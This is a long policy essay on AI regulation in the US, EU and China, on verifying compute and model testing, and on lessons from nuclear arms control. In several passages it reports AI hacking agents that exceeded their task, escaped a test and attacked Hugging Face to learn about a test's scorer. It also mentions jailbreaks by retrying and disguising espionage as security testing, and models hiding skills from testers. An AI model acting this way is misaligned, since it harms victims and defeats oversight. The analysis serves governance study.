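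A year after vetoing the earlier bill, Newsom signed Wiener's milder SB 53. It requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It has no compulsory audits or shutdown requirement, and it omits the earlier bill's liability rules. Anthropic endorsed it. The weaker text appealed to developers, but it also had a policy rationale, because an expert group that Newsom set up after the veto had recommended starting with transparency.

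SB 53's definitions leave a large gap for cyber risk. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Read literally, it might not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. A federal official trying to answer Beijing's question about stray agents could get little help from such a law.

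SB 813, another Californian bill introduced in 2025, would have let private organisations approved by the state certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a similar exchange. It argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that many other interests, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry, might try to capture a central AI regulator. That fits what Wei and colleagues heard about competition. But private certifiers would have their own reason to be lenient, because developers could take their business elsewhere. California did not enact the bill in 2025, so this is a prediction about how its certifiers would have behaved.

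New York's RAISE Act was originally stronger than SB 53. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after negotiating changes that removed the ban, cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million and brought most of the text close to California's. It still requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

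Technology companies had lobbied for changes, and Leading the Future had named Bores as its first target while the bill was waiting for Hochul's decision. Hochul presented the revision as a common benchmark with California. Consistency between states is a benefit, but the industry also wanted it, so it is hard to tell from her explanation whether the revision was made for that benefit or because of industry pressure.

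### The attempt to override the states

The companies' larger aim has been to stop states from regulating AI, or at least to replace state laws with a single federal one. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that AI companies get relief from state rules in return for cooperating with the federal government, and it based its case largely on competition with China. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years.

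Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, said a patchwork of state laws would help China win. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry was still making much the same argument a year later.

The Senate nevertheless voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because many supporters gave up after a compromise collapsed the night before. State officials opposed the moratorium to keep their powers, and child-safety campaigners and musicians opposed it to protect particular laws. Cyber risk played little part. The vote is still the clearest case of a legislature rejecting what much of the industry wanted, and it suggests that the argument about China is weak when used for a policy that threatens something voters already value.

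Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in it he described the United States as being in a race with adversaries for supremacy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the prospect of a federal lawsuit may discourage a state from passing one.

### The European delay

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Separate duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or running critical infrastructure, were due to begin in August 2026.

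Companies had tried to weaken the Act from the start. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues about attempts to widen its exemption for open-source models and raise the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced. They also said that Cédric O, a former senior French official who later co-founded the AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. France and Germany supported lighter treatment of their own developers, so the pressure came from within Europe as well as from American companies.

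In 2026 the EU postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had publicly asked for a two-year pause. La Notizia reports that 114 companies and nine civil society organisations took part in the five consultations that prepared the wider package of digital changes. The Commission's own reason for the delay was that the technical standards needed for compliance weren't ready.

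Japan Today's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) reports that the EU also cites competition, aiming to cut red tape so its companies can catch up with American and Chinese rivals. The campaigners say industry pressure led the Commission to propose changes that could severely weaken its AI rules. The lopsided consultations support this claim, but the missing standards might have forced some delay anyway.

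The damage to cyber governance is smaller than headlines suggest, because the duties on developers of powerful models stayed in place. But hospitals and power companies may have to wait longer for safer products, and the duties on developers will work only if officials are willing to enforce them against American companies while the US government threatens tariffs.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI admitted its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an agreement with Trump. Each company agreed to set up internal controls and a team to run them, work with outside auditors, and create an independent board committee to supervise the work. The companies also agreed to try to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times'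 *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

A few days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Its stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI. It had 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in regulation. At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, one of which was cybersecurity and critical infrastructure (RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)).

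Scott Kupor, one of the Force's leaders, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz before joining the government, and the firm's two founders are among Leading the Future's largest donors. This is a typical case of the revolving door between industry and government. It doesn't show that Kupor has favoured his old firm, but the public has reason to want more than his assurance that he hasn't.

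The companies met the Force on 3 December and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by the end of 2026 each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold the first board review by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding.

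These steps address the right problem. An auditor who had seen OpenAI's alerts in June might have asked why the test was still running. But each company chooses and pays its auditor, and the published terms set no penalty for ignoring the auditor. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, might be able to act if a company misled the public about its safeguards. It has already demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Force, a voluntary partnership with companies he may have to sue.

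The accord was not clearly a victory for industry lobbying. The companies got a milder arrangement than a licensing law, but Anthropic's chief executive was publicly asking for compulsory rules by then. Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax and has his own reasons for disliking regulation. The documents show that his administration puts American leadership first, but not that it would have accepted a binding law if the companies had all asked for one.

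### Whether a concentrated industry is easier to bind

The small number of frontier developers may also make regulation easier. A regulator can visit half a dozen laboratories, and if one of the largest decides that rules would help its business, the industry's opposition may split. This happened with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer.

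The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and in the early 1980s helped lead the campaign against restricting them. In 1986 it endorsed international limits. The following year governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. DuPont still resisted a complete phase-out. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the science didn't justify drastic cuts. Later that month a scientific panel reported ozone losses over much of the northern hemisphere, and within days the company announced it would stop making CFCs.

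Better evidence clearly mattered, but so did money. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. The company was developing more expensive substitutes, which would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. It also feared new American rules that would not apply to its European competitors, whereas a treaty would bind them too. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont saw a commercial advantage in regulation.

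AI companies share some of these incentives. Anthropic supported SB 53, and its money helped offset Leading the Future's. One person Wei and colleagues interviewed thought large companies might want the law to copy their existing practices, so that competitors would have to pay for the same precautions. A laboratory that already seals its test networks and employs people to watch its agents loses little if the law requires every other laboratory to do the same.

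The comparison doesn't hold for limits on capability. DuPont could sell the same customers a different chemical, but a frontier developer has no harmless substitute for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because a bank's security team wants to buy the same skill that makes the model dangerous. Powerful models are also the core of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business, whereas CFCs were only 2 per cent of DuPont's. And a chemical company can stop supplying CFCs by closing its plants, but a developer can't recall model parameters it has published.

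DuPont's record therefore gives more hope for common rules on containment and incident reporting than for a cap on how well models can hack. But the company changed sides after the United States had banned most CFC spray cans and was considering wider restrictions. Even for containment, AI companies may need a similar threat of domestic law before they fully support an international one. They would also want the international law to bind their Chinese competitors.

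### How Beijing and its AI companies influence each other

Chinese AI companies can't fund election challengers to officials who oppose them, and the state has much stronger means of disciplining companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant from selling shares to the public, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. The next year they fined its affiliate Alibaba about $2.8 billion. State bodies have also taken small "golden shares" in subsidiaries of large technology companies, which can come with a board seat. A company must satisfy the internet regulator before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public.

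Companies still have influence, because officials need their expertise and want them to succeed. In April 2023 the regulator published draft rules for generative AI that would have made providers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. After companies and scholars objected, the final version asked providers to take effective measures to improve both. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes how academics and people in the industry help shape such rules before the party and the ministries settle them.

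The final rules also exempted AI that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. This was a sensible concession to researchers, but it means these rules wouldn't cover a Chinese laboratory's internal test of hacking agents, the kind of test in which OpenAI lost control of its own agents.

Competition with the United States also seems to have made the Chinese government more reluctant to regulate. In 2025 it dropped a planned comprehensive AI law from its legislative programme, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that it could compete with American developers. The timing suggests that the government did not want to burden a successful industry, though it did not give this as a reason. China has relied partly on voluntary commitments. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments arranged by a state-backed industry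 alliance, almost two years before the White House obtained its own.

Beijing can overrule commercial interests. In 2025 officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying some Nvidia chips that many of them wanted, because the government preferred to build up domestic suppliers. The leadership could probably require every laboratory to seal its test networks faster than Congress could, but outsiders would find it harder than in the United States to learn whether officials were enforcing the rule.

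## Whether compliance could be verified

Foreign governments will want to check that a country is enforcing its AI rules, and how much they can check depends on what the rules cover. Training a frontier model takes a huge building full of chips. Testing a model before release takes far fewer computers but also depends on honest records. Running a model for millions of users also takes many chips, though the operator can spread them among ordinary data centres. Using a model to break into a network may take only one server.

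### Training a frontier model

Suppose a company wants to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of the rated peak of Nvidia's H100, the company needs:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 chips

The chips draw about 200 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each including a share of the cooling and other equipment. That is as much as roughly 170,000 American homes use. At $30,000 each, the chips alone cost more than $4 billion. A project this size also needs a substation, cooling plant, building crews and enormous orders from a few suppliers, so it would be very hard to hide.

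Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer detect it. They think satellite images work well above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because a data centre of that size fits in a fairly small building but needs the cooling equipment of a much larger one. Below that, the smaller the site, the more ordinary it looks. The table uses their rounder figure of 1 kilowatt per chip, and the times assume the same chip speed as before.

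| Chips | Power | What a satellite could see | Time to do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to do 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 5 months | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or big chillers on a small building | 4 years | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hotel or supermarket | 40 years | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 400 years | 10 months |

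The 10-megawatt limit comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But a government could also disguise a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

A treaty that capped only the largest runs could tolerate one hidden site of 10,000 chips, because that site would need four years to finish the example run. A government might split the run among 15 such sites, but it would have to hide all of them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes that splitting the run would reduce efficiency only slightly. MIRI's draft agreement is much more vulnerable to hidden sites because it sets its cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, which a single site of 10,000 chips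 could exceed in about three days.

### Finding and counting the chips

Governments could avoid some of this searching by tracking chips from the factory. In a chip register, the maker gives each chip an identity number and reports who bought it. Owners then report where the chip is and whether they have sold it, and inspectors check random samples until the chips are scrapped.

This should work for new chips if China also opened its factories to inspection, since a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. More work would trace many of the others, but perhaps a million would remain untraced, enough for nearly seven clusters the size of the one in the example.

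*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can't be more than 200 kilometres from the server. The technique is new, and it can detect smuggling but not stop it. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some form of location tracking. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee passed the act in 2026 and that the Senate put a version in its annual defence bill.

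Inspectors can already visit a data centre and count the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as ready to use, but they take a lot of staff and show only what is there on the day. The strictest audits would add short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, and these aren't yet feasible.

Even when the host government is friendly, inspections can take years to settle a case. In 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), American agents and Singaporean police made on-site checks, but the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

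If two governments distrusted every monitoring device, they could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort, because chips earn nothing while they are off.

### Checking what a data centre is doing

An inspector can count 145,000 chips without learning what they are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies declare their work and that verifiers then check four things: whether the declarations are accurate, whether the declared work follows the rules, whether known chips are doing anything else, and whether there are hidden chips. Because a cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, the paper proposes six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which might eventually cover all four questions.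 The layers are security features inside chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

Inspectors could check whether a developer's declaration was accurate by re-running parts of its training log. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and code. An inspector picks a copy at random, repeats the training recorded after it, and checks whether the result roughly matches the next copy. If a tenth of the log were false, 30 random checks would miss it only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). However, a developer might fabricate a log that passes, and researchers haven't finished the tests needed to catch this.

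**Power sensors** would help inspectors find work that the developer left out of the log. They would use the readings to estimate how much computing the chips had done, then compare that estimate with the declared total. Small discrepancies could be measurement error. In the example, an error of 1 per cent is 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times MIRI's cap.

**Network taps** read the data that passes between machines. In one version that Harack and colleagues describe, the tap records only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what the data are. The company later brings the data to a sealed data centre that both governments guard. A program there confirms that the data match the fingerprint and checks them against the rules, and only the verdict leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*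 (2026) proposes a device for capturing the traffic, which is so far only a schematic design.

**On-chip mechanisms** would make each chip keep a signed record of its work. Some chips already have features that could support this. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and confidential computing lets it process data that even its owner can't read. The security record of these features is mixed. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. Owners usually can't repair a flaw in the physical chip.

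**Whistleblower programmes** need no new technology. Inspectors would meet employees regularly and ask whether the company's declarations matched their work. Meta credited 529 people as contributors to its Llama 3 models and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini, so hiding a large project would mean trusting many people to keep quiet. But a government could use a small, loyal team, which will become easier as AI does more of the research. An engineer in Beijing who reported a violation to American inspectors would also take a huge personal risk.

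| Method | Readiness | Main cost | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for old ones | Record-keeping and spot checks | Who owns how many chips, and where |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Available for large sites | Analysts, and help from power companies | Size and rough power use of a site |
| Inspection visits | Available | Trained staff | Layout, equipment and possible targets for sabotage |
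| Network taps | Designs only | Devices at every data centre, and perhaps redesigned network equipment | Models and data, if the tap leaks |
| Power sensors | Analysis unfinished | Up to one sensor per chip | When and how hard the chips are working |
| On-chip mechanisms | Some features exist, but a major power might break them | About $120 billion to replace four million chips | Very little if secure, possibly everything if not |
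| Re-running a log | Partly developed | A separate cluster that both sides trust | Models, data and methods, unless the cluster is sealed |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could start soon | Staff, rewards and protection | Whatever employees disclose beyond the agreed questions |

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design, build and install taps and similar devices in as little as several months, while a new on-chip mechanism would take years to reach enough chips. Several months seems optimistic for a system that rivals would trust, because Baker and colleagues say the most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around the chips.

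Nobody has yet made an effort on that scale. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one prominent type of device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes strong support from political leaders, which current American policy doesn't provide. Some cooperation has begun outside government. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) brings Chinese and Western researchers together to study what the two countries could verify.

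### Testing a model before release

A government that relies on a rival's safety tests needs to know that the testers examined the real model, that the developer hadn't trained it to fail on purpose, and that the public later received the same version.

A developer may refuse to hand over its model, and testers may refuse to reveal their questions because the developer could train the model to get around them. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected a program together and ran it on their private data without showing the data to one another. Harack thinks this technology is good enough for commercial models now, but he wouldn't trust it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

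A fingerprint of the model file could show whether the developer had changed the model after the test. This is easy with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the file and check its fingerprint. Users of a commercial service see only the model's answers, so they would need signed records from the company's chips. A fingerprint can't reveal whether either kind of model has learned to hide its hacking skills from testers.

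Open-weight models need a stricter test because users can remove the safeguards. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times. Treaty inspectors should therefore measure what an open-weight model can do after a serious attempt to remove its refusals.

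### Running a model at scale

Once a model is finished, its owner can run copies in many places, and from outside they look like any other computing. Cloud companies are more likely to detect them than anyone using satellites, because they can ask who their customers are. The US rule of November 2026 on chips in overseas data centres requires operators serving companies in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries to identify the end users. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* adds that the US government will treat a data centre that doesn't answer questions about its end users as potentially in violation. This gives operators a reason to answer, but a customer can still hide its identity by using a shell company.

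The rule's threshold of roughly 750 chips is better suited to training than to cyber risk. In 100 days, 750 chips could complete only about 0.5 per cent of the example training run. But if one copy of a strong model needed 16 chips, a customer could run more than 40 copies without reaching the threshold, and each copy could control many agents at once.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their AI computing power remotely. Most of the rest is inside China, so American questions to foreign data centres don't cover it. An agreement on large deployments would therefore require China to ask its own cloud companies similar questions and let outsiders check a sample of the answers.

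### Using a model to attack

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy test took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that buys 84 chip-hours, or five or six chips for the length of the run. The training run in the example takes about 350 million chip-hours, roughly four million times as many. A large model might need 16 chips just to hold its parameters, but these would draw only about 22 kilowatts. Neither satellites nor power companies would detect them, and an intruder could rent the machines under a false name.

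Baker and colleagues' proposals mainly cover work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They think on-chip features and network taps might also cover small uses of a frontier model, for example by encrypting its parameters so that only monitored chips can run them. Encryption would come too late for any model whose parameters are already public.

Harack and colleagues are optimistic about much of AI verification but consider robust agreements against creating cyberweapons infeasible, because states can develop and stockpile these weapons in secret. A promise not to attack hospitals is a little easier to check, since hospital staff usually know when their systems have failed, though investigators then have to find out who was responsible.

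### How limits wear out

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. If these methods cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 145,000 chips would take about 5,400 after three years, fewer than satellites can reliably find. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but each time they would have to inspect more sites, including smaller ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses restricting the research as well, by reviewing the code that runs on monitored chips, but acknowledges that this can't prevent progress in secret data centres. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit could last indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the newest models while defenders prepare for everyone to have similar ones.

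A thief could steal a trained model without a data centre, because a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A register of chips would not record the theft.

A developer can distill a stronger model without breaking in, by training its own model on the stronger one's answers to a very large number of questions. The new model benefits from the computing that went into the stronger one, so it may become more capable than a treaty's cap on computing would otherwise allow. The stronger model's owner can look for accounts that send unusually many systematic questions, but the developer can spread its questions over many accounts or buy access through resellers.

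Copying a model through distillation may not transfer every skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason Kimi K3 did poorly on ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. Kimi K3 failed at the hardest levels. If American models refuse to write such attacks for customers, a developer copying them would collect few examples, though this explanation is only a guess.

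In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched a model almost seven months older, but AISI treats this as weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than tasks.

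Kimi K3's later results suggest a similar gap. It did slightly better on The Last Ones than Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. If the four-to-seven-month lag also applied to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that it can't predict from its results whether open-weight models will reproduce the recent jumps by frontier models.

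### What a few months are worth to defenders

Three extra months before attackers get an equivalent open-weight model can matter much more to some organisations than to others. If a software maker with early access to a new model needs 60 days to find and fix a flaw, and hospitals then take 90 days to install the fix, the whole process takes about five months. If open-weight models lag by four months, attackers would have an equivalent model about a month before the hospitals had installed the fix. If the lag is seven months, the hospitals would finish about two months early. The longer lag would make no difference to a bank that installs fixes within a week, because it would be safe even with the shorter one, or to a factory that never updates its machines and so would remain vulnerable.

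During this period, criminals can still sometimes trick a commercial model into helping them, as the operators of GTG-1002 did. But the model's developer can watch for misuse and close their accounts, which it can't do with an open-weight model. Attacks may also become cheaper once an open-weight model catches up. AISI estimated that a full attempt on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, against about $85 with the older Claude models that performed similarly.

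A rule that delayed open releases by a few months would be unusually easy to verify, because a developer can't secretly release a model to the public. It would also protect slower defenders when they most needed it. But the rule would be hard to enforce. Governments could punish a developer that released a model early, but they couldn't recall the copies, and someone might leak the model anonymously.

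### Telling a runaway agent from a state attack

An investigator who finds an AI agent in a power company's network has to work out which model it used, who was running it and what they had told it to do. The victim's logs may help identify the model, since the agent's commands and mistakes could resemble those of a known one. But anyone can run Kimi K3, so finding that an agent used it wouldn't show which country was behind the attack. Harack and colleagues note that states often can't discover who has attacked them, because attackers can disguise the source.

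An agent's behaviour gives some clues to its purpose. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mainly sought information about how a test's scorer worked, which would be an odd priority for a spy agency. An intrusion that goes straight to the controls of a power station and then waits quietly looks more like the work of a state preparing for war. Neither clue is conclusive, though. A spy agency could disguise its agent's purpose by having it pursue something pointless, and an agent that had escaped from a realistic hacking exercise might target a power station because that was its task in the exercise.

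The operator usually holds the best evidence, which is the record of the agent's instructions, reasoning and commands. OpenAI had kept the reasoning logs of the agents at Hugging Face and let METR read them, which allowed METR to say that the agents had knowingly gone beyond their task. Logs can still mislead an honest investigator. GTG-1002's operators had disguised their espionage as a security test, so the record by itself might look like an authorised test that had gone too far.

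If a laboratory regularly gave a neutral body cryptographic fingerprints of its agents' logs, it could later prove that it hadn't rewritten them after an attack. But the laboratory's government still couldn't prove that its intelligence service had no secret machines elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues suggest drawing conclusions from who reports a violation. A cloud company or host government should normally notice a violation before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one could indicate complicity. That inference would have been wrong in July 2026, when OpenAI didn't report its agents' attack because it didn't yet know about it. A failure to report therefore justifies urgent questions but is weak grounds for retaliation.

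An investigator can therefore often recognise a runaway agent if the operator finds it quickly and opens its logs. Without the operator's help, an attack that used an open-weight model on rented servers could stay unexplained for months, whether it came from a state, a criminal or a careless laboratory. The US-China incident channel could provide that help, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November 2026 that it was not yet operating. Even if a minister said within minutes that an attack was an accident, the other side's engineers would need the logs to check.

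## What nuclear arms control shows

An inspector who sees enough of a laboratory's records to rule out cheating may also learn enough to help someone attack it. Arms-control negotiators have struggled with this problem for a century. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call it the transparency–security trade-off and think it largely explains why governments so seldom limit their weapons, even when they could all save money by doing so.

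### When an agreement can hold

Their model has two states. One might secretly build a new weapon, and the other watches for signs of it. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying, G is what the state would gain from the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. Success also ends the agreement, because the model assumes a newly armed state will reveal its weapon to gain bargaining power.

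Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 20 per cent chance of success, monitors need at least a 38 per cent chance of catching it. If the effort has a 30 per cent chance, they need at least 71 per cent. Now suppose that monitoring with more than a 60 per cent chance of catching the effort would reveal so much that the other state would be tempted to attack. An agreement is then possible in the slower case (20 per cent) but not in the faster one (30 per cent).

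AI cyber capability is closer to the faster case, since a developer can improve a model's hacking skills in months. The owner of a cyber weapon would also want to keep it secret, because potential victims would otherwise fix the flaws it uses. If a cheat's success stays hidden, only monitors can expose the cheating, and the detection rate they need in the slower case rises from 38 to 50 per cent.

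States can avoid the trade-off when they can check on each other without inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit their largest warships because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the yard. They failed to limit armies and aircraft. Factories could switch quickly from airliners to bombers, so a limit on aircraft would have required inspections, and Britain opposed inspections partly to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war material were. A government might resist AI inspections to hide a similar weakness, such as poor security at its best laboratories.

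Vaynman later studied dual-use technology with another political scientist. They asked how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look reveals secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Five of their cases had both problems, including drones and cyber weapons. Of those five, only biological weapons led to an arms-control treaty, and that treaty has no inspections.

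AI cyber capability seems to belong with these five. Its civilian and military uses look alike, and the same model may write a bank's software and plan an army's supplies, so a thorough inspection could expose both. The two scholars expect efforts to control military AI to fail for such reasons, and suggest regulating how states use these technologies instead of what they possess. Under such rules, other governments could respond only after the damage was done.

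That forecast treats AI as one technology, but frontier training sites are large and rare, which makes them more like nuclear reactors. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to carry less risk at civilian sites in an open society. That description fits an American company's data centre quite well but hardly fits a Chinese military laboratory.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan for controlling nuclear weapons to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every uranium mine and dangerous nuclear plant in the world. It would license and inspect other nuclear work, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after these controls were working.

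The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before controls. It also refused to give up its veto. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

The plan failed mainly because of the order of its steps. Moscow would have had to stop its bomb programme and admit foreign inspectors while Washington still had a nuclear monopoly and American bomber crews knew very little about where Soviet industry was. Dario Amodei's offer to China has some of the same weakness because it would leave American chip controls in place.

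### Satellites and missiles

American officials had doubts about inspections too. A 1951 CIA report, which Coe and Vaynman quote, warned that freer inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but also increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". In 1964 the two governments discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Washington wanted inspectors at missile and space-launch sites, Moscow refused, and the talks failed.

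Eight years later, in May 1972, they reached two agreements that required no inspectors, through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each side to two small missile defense sites. Each government would use its own satellites to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

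Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change. Vaynman later added that missiles had also become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for missiles and spacecraft, but by the end of the decade it was putting its missiles in underground silos. Under either explanation, the negotiators limited what satellites could count. Satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, and SALT I didn't limit warheads. Both countries went on to fit more of them to each missile. A cap on very large AI training runs could have a similar result if developers turned to methods of improving their models that need less computing power.

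The two governments didn't need to want the same thing from an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) identifies three aims that negotiators may have: disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. It finds that the Nixon administration combined all three in the ABM Treaty. An American official who wants to preserve a lead in AI could therefore support the same limit as one who fears an accident, provided that Beijing also saw a benefit in it.

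Historians disagree about how much nuclear arms control treaties achieved and why governments signed them. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, argues that verified agreements kept the arms race from getting worse, though he also credits a good deal of luck. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, thinks Washington and Moscow used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the world, as well as to seek stability. If he is right, the nearest AI equivalent would be a deal between Washington and Beijing to keep the strongest models away from everyone else. Scott Bessent has suggested something like this.

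The superpowers finally accepted intrusive inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of land-based missiles. These missiles moved on trucks, so satellites alone couldn't verify the ban. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration had demanded inspections "anytime anywhere". American officials later realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have been free to visit factories that worked on stealth technology.

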